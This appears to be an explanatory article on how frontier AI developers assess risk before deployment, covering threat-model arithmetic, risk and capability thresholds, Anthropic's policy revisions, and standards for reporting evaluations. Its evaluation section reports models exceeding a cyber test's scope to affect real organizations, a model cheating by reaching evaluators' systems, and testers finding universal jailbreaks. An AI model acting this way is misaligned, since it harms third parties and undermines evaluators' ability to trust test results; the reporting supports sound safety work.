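# Pre-deployment risk assessments for frontier AI: what they contain, how they are shared with regulators, and how the NIST AI Risk Management Framework applies

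## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a developer's documented judgment of the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause, made before the model is put to use. It covers how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The practice mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Makers of drugs, cars and airliners have long had to do something similar before releasing a new product.

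In a pre-deployment risk assessment, a developer's staff work out whether they can defend releasing a newly trained frontier model to everyone, releasing it with restrictions or withholding it. Suppose testing shows that the model is very good at finding security flaws in software. Most customers would use that skill to repair their own systems, but a few might use it to break into a hospital's.

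### Terms and steps

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is the model's skill at finding flaws. Harm is the damage, such as a hospital losing its patient records and having to cancel operations. Likelihood is the chance of that harm over a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

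*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes two technical meanings of "risk". ISO 31000, the general international standard for managing risk, defines it as any effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Pre-deployment assessments use the safety definition, so they don't count a delayed product launch as a risk, though ISO 31000 would.

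Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected harm, but very different risks can have the same expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths each year both give an expected harm of ten deaths a year. Few people would treat the two alike, so a careful assessment gives likelihood and severity separately.

Standards divide the work up in slightly different ways, but the order is roughly this:

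1. Identify the risks. Staff list the ways in which the model could lead to harm, whether through misuse or through its own misbehavior. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what companies' safety policies might contain, includes unlikely risks here if the harm would be severe.
2. Analyze them. For each risk, staff estimate likelihood and severity. They draw on tests of the model, on experience with earlier models and on outside experts. In the example, they would want to know whether the model can only point to a flaw or can also write a working attack.
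3. Compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability or risk that the developer fixed in advance. Risk standards call this step "risk evaluation", which is confusing, because in AI an "evaluation" is a test of a model.
4. Add safeguards. The developer might install a filter that blocks requests for attack code, or check the identity of customers who want the model for security work.
5. Reassess. Some attackers will get past the filter, and staff have to estimate how many and what they could then do. The UK guide warns that safeguards chosen in advance may prove insufficient. It mentions one test common in other industries, that the remaining risk be "as low as reasonably practicable".
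6. Decide. Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), distinguish four cases. A model that is incredibly unlikely to pose severe risks needs no extra restrictions. If the assessment has found no severe risk but notable uncertainty remains, for instance about what further training could add to the model, the developer should monitor it closely and restrict its use somewhat. A model that is dangerous in some uses and safe in others needs guardrails against the dangerous uses. If the developer cannot reduce severe risks with sufficiently high confidence, it should not deploy the model.
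7. Record the decision, the evidence for it and the reasons for accepting the risk that remains. Without the reasons, an outsider can see what the developer chose but cannot check whether the choice was sound.

Steps 4 and 5 may go round several times before anyone can decide.

### Related documents and checks

Several other things have similar names, and each can exist without the others. A developer may present one of them as if it were a risk assessment.

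| Item | What it is | How it can exist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or tends to do | University researchers can test a model and publish the score without judging whether anyone should release it. |
| System card | The document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards | A developer can list scores and safeguards and never state whether the remaining risk is acceptable. |
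| Safety framework | A developer's standing policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards | A company can adopt the policy before it has trained any model dangerous enough to reach a threshold. |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A developer can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, with no standing policy and no published card. |
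| Outside audit | An independent body's examination of a model or of the developer's procedures | An auditor can examine a model whose developer has written no assessment at all. |

A full assessment draws on most of these. Evaluations supply evidence for the analysis, the safety framework supplies the thresholds, and a safety case can present the argument for release. A confidential memo concluding that a model is too dangerous to release is also a complete risk assessment, even though no system card will follow and nobody has made a case that the model is safe.

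A pre-deployment risk assessment includes more than evaluation results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an assessment that a developer could share before deployment as containing both the evaluation results, such as a score on a hacking test, and the developer's justification for why deployment is safe given those results.

### What counts as deployment

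Shevlane and colleagues define deployment as making a model available for use, for instance by building it into a product or offering it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. This definition is clear enough for an ordinary public launch but harder to apply to other cases, and whether those cases count as deployment determines when an assessment is due.

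Developers commonly use a new model for their own coding and research before any customer sees it. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. An assessment finished just before the announcement would have come at least six weeks too late for the risks of internal use. For example, a model that writes the company's software could insert subtle flaws into it, and thieves could steal a model that the public has never heard of. It is therefore useful to assess risk both before internal deployment (use inside the developer) and before external deployment (release to customers or the public). Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report whenever a developer internally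 deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, and the rules in California, New York and the EU now cover internal use too.

In a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 28 of the 36 experts who answered the question (77.8%) agreed that companies should treat internal deployments much like external ones. Experts agreed less strongly with this than with pre-deployment risk assessment in general, with average answers of 0.97 and 1.90 on a scale from -2 to 2.

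A limited preview, in which a few chosen customers get the model early, is a small external deployment. It exposes fewer people to the model and also produces evidence. Shevlane and colleagues describe safe release as gradual, with each expansion of access based on what the developer has learned so far. An assessment for a preview can therefore be narrower than one for a public launch, but it cannot replace the later assessment, because anonymous members of the public are more likely to misuse the model than trusted security firms are.

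A developer may train a released model further or connect it to new tools such as a web browser, and either change can create risks that the original assessment did not cover. Repeating the whole assessment for every small correction would be wasteful. Shevlane and colleagues propose evaluating any update that could increase risk and putting large changes through the full procedure. They suggest measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training, as a share of the original, or by the gain on important benchmarks. The benchmark gain seems the better guide to danger, since a little extra training can add a skill that affects risk. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 80.4% of respondents agreed that developers should repeat the assessment for significant updates, but 13.7% disagreed, one of the higher levels of dissent in the survey.

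Models with published weights are the hardest to assess. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access can monitor how people use the model, tighten its safeguards and shut the service down. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies, and it cannot recall them. Other people can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so the assessment has to cover how they could change the model as well as the model as released. Anderljung and colleagues ask for something similar with every frontier model. They would waive extra restrictions only if severe risk remains incredibly unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts and found that 84.3% agreed that companies should not publish the weights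 of powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe.

### Where the practice came from

Some AI companies were already assessing models before release when researchers began documenting the practice in 2023. That May, Toby Shevlane and co-authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published "Model evaluation for extreme risks". They focused on harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and proposed a "deployment risk assessment" to determine whether a model is safe to deploy and which guardrails it needs. They also suggested that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum time for testing before release.

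The expert survey came out the same month. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society and received 51 responses. They asked about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Pre-deployment risk assessment had the highest average support. Forty-seven respondents strongly agreed with it, three somewhat agreed and one was neutral, so 98% were in favor. The researchers had picked the sample for its expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the figure reflects agreement within that field, not among AI researchers at large. The statement was also easy to accept because it included the phrase "extensive measures" without defining how extensive they should be. Notifying a government before deployment had less support, at 72.5%.

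Governments took up the idea quickly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on testing, security and information sharing. They promised, among other things, to have their systems tested internally and externally before release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same month, called for binding rules. The UK government published its guide in October, days before it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The first item on the guide's list was more demanding than the July commitments. It described a risk assessment before development and deployment, thresholds set in advance, and readiness to pause if the agreed safeguards were missing. The guide stressed that these were possible policies and that it did not impose them.

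At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do much of this in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were not legally binding, but they gave outsiders a published standard to hold the companies to.

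### The public bodies, and the change from "AI" to "SI"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, is the US body that comes up most often in this subject. It develops measurements and standards, and in January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST also houses the government's center for testing frontier models. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

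Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government research body that tests models and has worked with the American center. Neither is a regulator. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a regulatory role and supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In California, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response.

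The American center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn away from regulation and toward innovation. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming changed little else, and the center's current task list repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

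On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order adopts the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" that NIST (2026) released in December is therefore the successor to the AI RMF, not a framework specifically for superintelligence in the researchers'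 sense.

Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments. The order does not apply to the wording of statutes, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

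## Risk scenarios, thresholds and acceptable risk

An assessment begins with a list of the risks it covers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which models do the work of the people who build them. Automated research harms nobody directly, but it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. Some companies also include loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. A few include large-scale manipulation, for instance of an election.

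No developer can analyze every way a general-purpose model might cause harm, so developers must choose which risk scenarios to assess. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest choosing by the type and amount of harm at stake, and by whether someone else could intervene effectively later. By these criteria, a developer has the weakest case for omitting a scenario in which a single event causes large-scale harm and users get the model directly from the developer. A developer might also consider only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not the loss of jobs to AI.

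A developer that excludes a risk scenario from its assessment should give a reason that outsiders can check and say what change would reverse the decision. For example, it could exclude chemical weapons because its model failed basic chemistry tests, and commit to reassessing after any further training in chemistry. Saying only that the risk seems remote would not be enough. Risk managers usually record this reasoning in a risk register, along with the scope, the assumptions and any later changes. However, Ziosi and colleagues found that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

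Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no row for cyberattack in its table of thresholds, although METR had counted cyber operations among the subjects of an earlier version. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Readers have to infer whether cyberattack fell short of that standard.

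### Building a scenario

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category for anyone to estimate its risk, so a risk scenario specifies a particular actor attempting a particular task, the step where that actor usually fails, what the model contributes at that step, and the harm that follows. Developers often call this a threat model.

Consider an invented model, Model M, which is good at finding flaws in software. All the figures for it are inventions too.

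1. **Actor.** Criminal gangs with ordinary computer skills make 200 attempts a year.
2. **Task.** They try to break into a hospital's network and lock its records until it pays a ransom.
3. **Bottleneck.** A gang has to find a flaw, which works in 20% of attempts. It then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, which succeeds 10% of the time, and spread through the network before anyone notices, which succeeds 25% of the time. Overall, 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. The second step is the bottleneck.
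4. **Model contribution.** With Model M, gangs succeed at the second step 20% of the time instead of 10%. That raises the overall success rate to 1%.
5. **Harm.** Each success costs $50 million in canceled treatment, repairs and ransom.

The bottleneck matters because a model can add little risk by helping with a step that attackers can already do. If 90% of gangs could write a working attack unaided, a model that enabled every gang to write one would raise the overall success rate by only a ninth.

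Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. Such a team lacks expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for one of those specialists, and the harm would be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

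### From a scenario to a number

For a scenario of this kind, the added expected harm per year is

**N × (p₁ − p₀) × H**

where N is the number of attempts per year, p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ is the success rate with it, and H is the harm per success. For Model M, 200 × (0.01 − 0.005) × $50 million comes to $50 million a year. That is one extra successful attack each year, on top of the one that would have happened anyway.

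Suppose the developer adds safeguards that remove 90% of the uplift. The success rate with the model falls to 0.55%, and the added harm falls to $5 million a year, or one extra success every ten years. This is the residual risk, and the estimate is imprecise because its inputs can vary.

| Assumptions, before safeguards | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $50 million |
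| 1,000 attempts instead of 200 | $250 million |
| Success rate rises only to 0.6% | $10 million |
| Each success costs $500 million | $500 million |
| 50 attempts, uplift of 0.1 percentage points, $10 million per success | $0.5 million |
| 1,000 attempts, uplift of 2 percentage points, $500 million per success | $10 billion |

The last two results differ by a factor of 20,000, while the safeguards changed the answer by a factor of ten. If the safeguards removed only half the uplift, the residual risk in the original case would be $25 million.

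Better tests of the model would help with only part of this, because they provide little information about how many gangs there are or what an attack costs a hospital. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

Even the uplift is hard to measure directly. By conventional statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), a trial would need about 4,700 attempts in each group to tell a 1% success rate from a 0.5% one. Testing only the bottleneck, where the rates are 20% and 10%, would take about 200 attempts in each group, which is a practical reason to break a scenario into steps. Koessler and colleagues add that a company can give each step to a different assessor, making it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate.

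The formula also works only if the model changes nothing except the success rate. If Model M attracts new criminals and attempts rise to 300, there will be three successes a year instead of one, and the added harm will be $100 million. An assessor who put N = 300 into the formula would get $75 million, because this calculation treats the newcomers as if they had already been attacking hospitals. It is safer to estimate total harm with the model and subtract total harm without it.

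Loss of control fits the formula poorly because nobody can count how often a model attempts it in a typical year. For that risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead sets out a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic expresses its confidence in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which avoids false precision but makes the total risk of losing control hard to compare with that of a cyberattack.

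### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Someone still has to decide whether $5 million a year is acceptable. Setting a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, settles that in advance. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must reduce it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

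These limits vary widely by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly likelihood of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Testers can check for a capability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. But capability is only one part of risk. It affects p₁ in the formula, but a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would try to cause harm or how well society could defend itself. Training compute, which laws often use, is an even rougher measure. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

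"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. For Model M, suppose society will tolerate $10 million a year of added harm from this scenario. With 200 attempts a year and $50 million in harm per success, the largest tolerable uplift is $10 million ÷ (200 × $50 million), or 0.1 percentage points. The overall success rate may therefore rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, which allows success at the bottleneck to rise from 10% to 12%, a figure testers can check. If there are actually 1,000 attempts a year, the tolerable uplift falls to 0.02 points and the 12% capability threshold is too high.

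The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and researchers understand poorly how models fail. A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept most of this but argue that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, for example by prompting a report to the board or a further round of tests. They add that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model.

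That reply seems correct but incomplete. A capability threshold has the same problem, because whoever chose it must have assumed something about the number of attackers and the harm they could do. Writing the assumptions down lets others dispute them. But when estimates can differ by a factor of thousands, a regulator could hardly enforce a $10 million limit, and Koessler and colleagues do not propose such a strict rule.

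### Absolute and marginal risk

The value of p₀ depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose a competitor already sells a model that raises the gangs' success rate to 0.9%. Model M adds $50 million a year compared with a world without AI, but only 200 × (0.01 − 0.009) × $50 million, or $10 million, compared with the competitor's model. The $10 million is M's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other models already allow. Absolute risk is the model's whole risk, regardless of what competitors have released.

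Marginal risk is worth assessing because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can get an equally good one elsewhere. But small increases add up. If ten developers in turn each raise the success rate by 0.1 points over the last model, each can report a marginal risk of only $10 million a year, while together they raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.5% and cost hospitals an extra $100 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, so two companies' marginal figures may not be comparable.

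Anthropic's current policy requires its risk reports to analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If the company finds that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, the report must also compare the company with competitors and describe the benefits. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must approve the report as well as the chief executive.

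### The companies' thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated machine-learning research; misalignment |
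| First weapons threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Baseline | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
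| Consequence | The company's own planned safeguards; stricter measures only as a recommendation to the whole industry | Safeguards before deployment or, at a higher "Critical" level, during development | Safeguards, with provision for halting deployment or development |

Google DeepMind's weapons threshold comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, although it gives no number. All three companies fix a baseline in the past, which helps prevent risk from building up unnoticed through a series of small increases. A rival's release in 2026, for example, does not change what people could do in 2021.

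The thresholds for automated research are harder to compare and apply. Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a measure of training scale and efficiency would normally grow 9-fold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

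### Changing a threshold before crossing it

According to Koessler and colleagues, one reason to fix thresholds in advance is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. A company that can rewrite a threshold just before reaching it has the same incentive. But the first thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and keeping a bad one would not protect anyone.

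A developer can move a risk threshold or change what it commits to do when a model reaches one. Anthropic did the second in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or if all competitors with such models can argue strongly that theirs are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

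Anthropic's (2026) announcement gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory study had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly and turned toward competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The policy also argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

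Ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite a threshold. Competition is a weaker reason, because it does not show that the models are safer, and every developer can make the same argument about every other. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. It welcomes the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *responsible scaling policy v3*, written by someone who developed the original idea with METR in 2023, defends the new version. It recalls that one aim of the original idea was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by declaring it unsafe to train a sufficiently capable model until those safeguards were ready.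 The new policy keeps some of that pressure through published goals, but Anthropic is not obliged to stop if it misses one.

Anthropic also revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, and its novel-weapons threshold in May. After the July change, the research threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason was that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is different from steady progress. The reason is coherent, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross when the company was close to it.

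In the autumn, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judged from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future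 models.

That announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to avoid reaching it. Even so, outsiders had to follow a definition that changed twice in four months, and Anthropic withheld some of the forecasts they would need to check its decision. Anthropic does publish each version with the changes marked, and its board must approve the changes. It would also help to require developers that revise a threshold to assess their current models against both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the revision makes no difference to any existing model, it is probably a clarification. If a model reaches the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should justify the revision with evidence about harm, not by saying it wasn't ready to meet the old requirement.

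Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets the company end that pause when it chooses, unless one of the two conditions for a required delay applies.

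## Evaluation results as evidence

Most of the evidence on whether a model has reached a developer's threshold comes from tests, but a score alone is hard to interpret. The threshold for the invented Model M allowed gangs to turn a flaw into a working attack 12% of the time, compared with 10% without the model. Suppose the developer reports that volunteers using the model succeeded 11% of the time. If that means 9 successes in 80 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 20%, so the model could give no help or be far above the threshold. An outsider would also want to know who the volunteers were, how long they had, and how many of their questions the model refused to answer.

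### What to report about a test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a reporting standard for system cards, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A card earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, but many of the criteria would also suit hacking tests.

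The table below follows STREAM, which covers who wrote and graded the tasks. The last row is an addition, because an outsider should also know who ran the test.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model tested, how it differs from the one customers will get, and which safeguards were on | An earlier version may be weaker than the final one. |
| Tasks | Their number and format, the scoring method, and a sample task with an answer | A model can guess some multiple-choice answers. |
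| Elicitation | The prompts, any extra training, and any attempts to get past refusals | A refusal can look like a lack of ability. |
| Tools and budget | The software the model could use, and the limits on time and text for each attempt | An attacker may have better tools and more time. |
| Human baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications, time, resources and pay | "Expert" can mean a professor of virology or a new graduate. |
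| Runs | The number of runs, with the average and usually the best score | The best run may show what an attacker could get by persisting. |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | A gap between two scores may be chance. |
| Alarming result | The result that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer fixed it in advance | Without this, a developer can explain away any score. |
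| Who ran it | The people who wrote, ran and graded the test, and their ties to the developer | Staff who want to launch a model may not test it hard. |

The entry on alarming results does the most to keep a developer honest. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, since the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has that ability, so the developer would have to test further. Many tests support one conclusion more strongly than the other, and a card should make clear which one.

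Human baselines can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If the experts are tired or badly paid, they score low and the model looks too dangerous. If the developer compares the model with specialists when the threat model concerns novices, the model may look too safe.

Some of these details would help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit them from the card if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement about them. They also stress that the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A card could meet every criterion and still describe a badly designed test, though its readers could see the flaws.

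### What each kind of test can show

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry association's member companies draw conclusions about risk from test results. In a relative assessment, they compare a new model with one they have already judged safe to release. If the new model is consistently weaker, or about as strong and will have the same safeguards, they can treat its risk as acceptable. In a bottleneck assessment, they check whether the model can do the step at which attackers usually fail. In a threat simulation, they have people or AI agents work through a large part of an attack, often both with and without the model.

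A relative assessment is cheap, but it cannot show that a model's risk is acceptable if the model is far more capable than every earlier one. A bottleneck assessment can, provided the experts have identified the right bottleneck. A threat simulation doesn't depend on that assumption, but it costs the most and takes the longest.

**Automated benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software usually scores. Developers can run them in hours and repeat them on every model, so they are good for tracking progress and for showing that a model is weak. High scores are poor evidence that a model is dangerous, because choosing the right answer about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying out the procedure. Small changes to a benchmark also affect scores. For its o3 model, OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory protocols to require open-ended answers. This made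 the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the score directly with scores on the original. If a second AI model grades the answers, it may favor those from its own model family.

**Expert red-teaming** means that specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, as an attacker would. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed benchmark cannot do, and they may find a rare but very harmful response that an average score would not show. They cannot tell how often ordinary users would get the same response. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and the hours they spent, so a card should report both.

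**Agent tasks** test whether a model can carry out a long piece of work with tools. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

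*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI had allowed agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI has since tightened that access. The change makes testing safer, but an agent with fewer tools may achieve less than a real attacker's would, and the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

Evaluators also need to read the logs behind agent scores. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that no model could solve it. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own testing systems, but its score would have shown only a failure. A success can be just as misleading if the model cheated to get it. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its count as a minimum, since the monitor may miss cases.

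**Safeguard tests** measure how hard it is to get harmful help from a model with its protections on. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert work are an obstacle to a casual user, but once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it. A developer therefore cannot use the figure to determine what share of the uplift its safeguards remove.

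### A randomized trial with novices

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory up to that time.

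The study's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They attempted five tasks, which together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

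The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models that cut novices' success by three-quarters and with models that more than doubled it.

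The group with AI did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded against 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome registered in advance.

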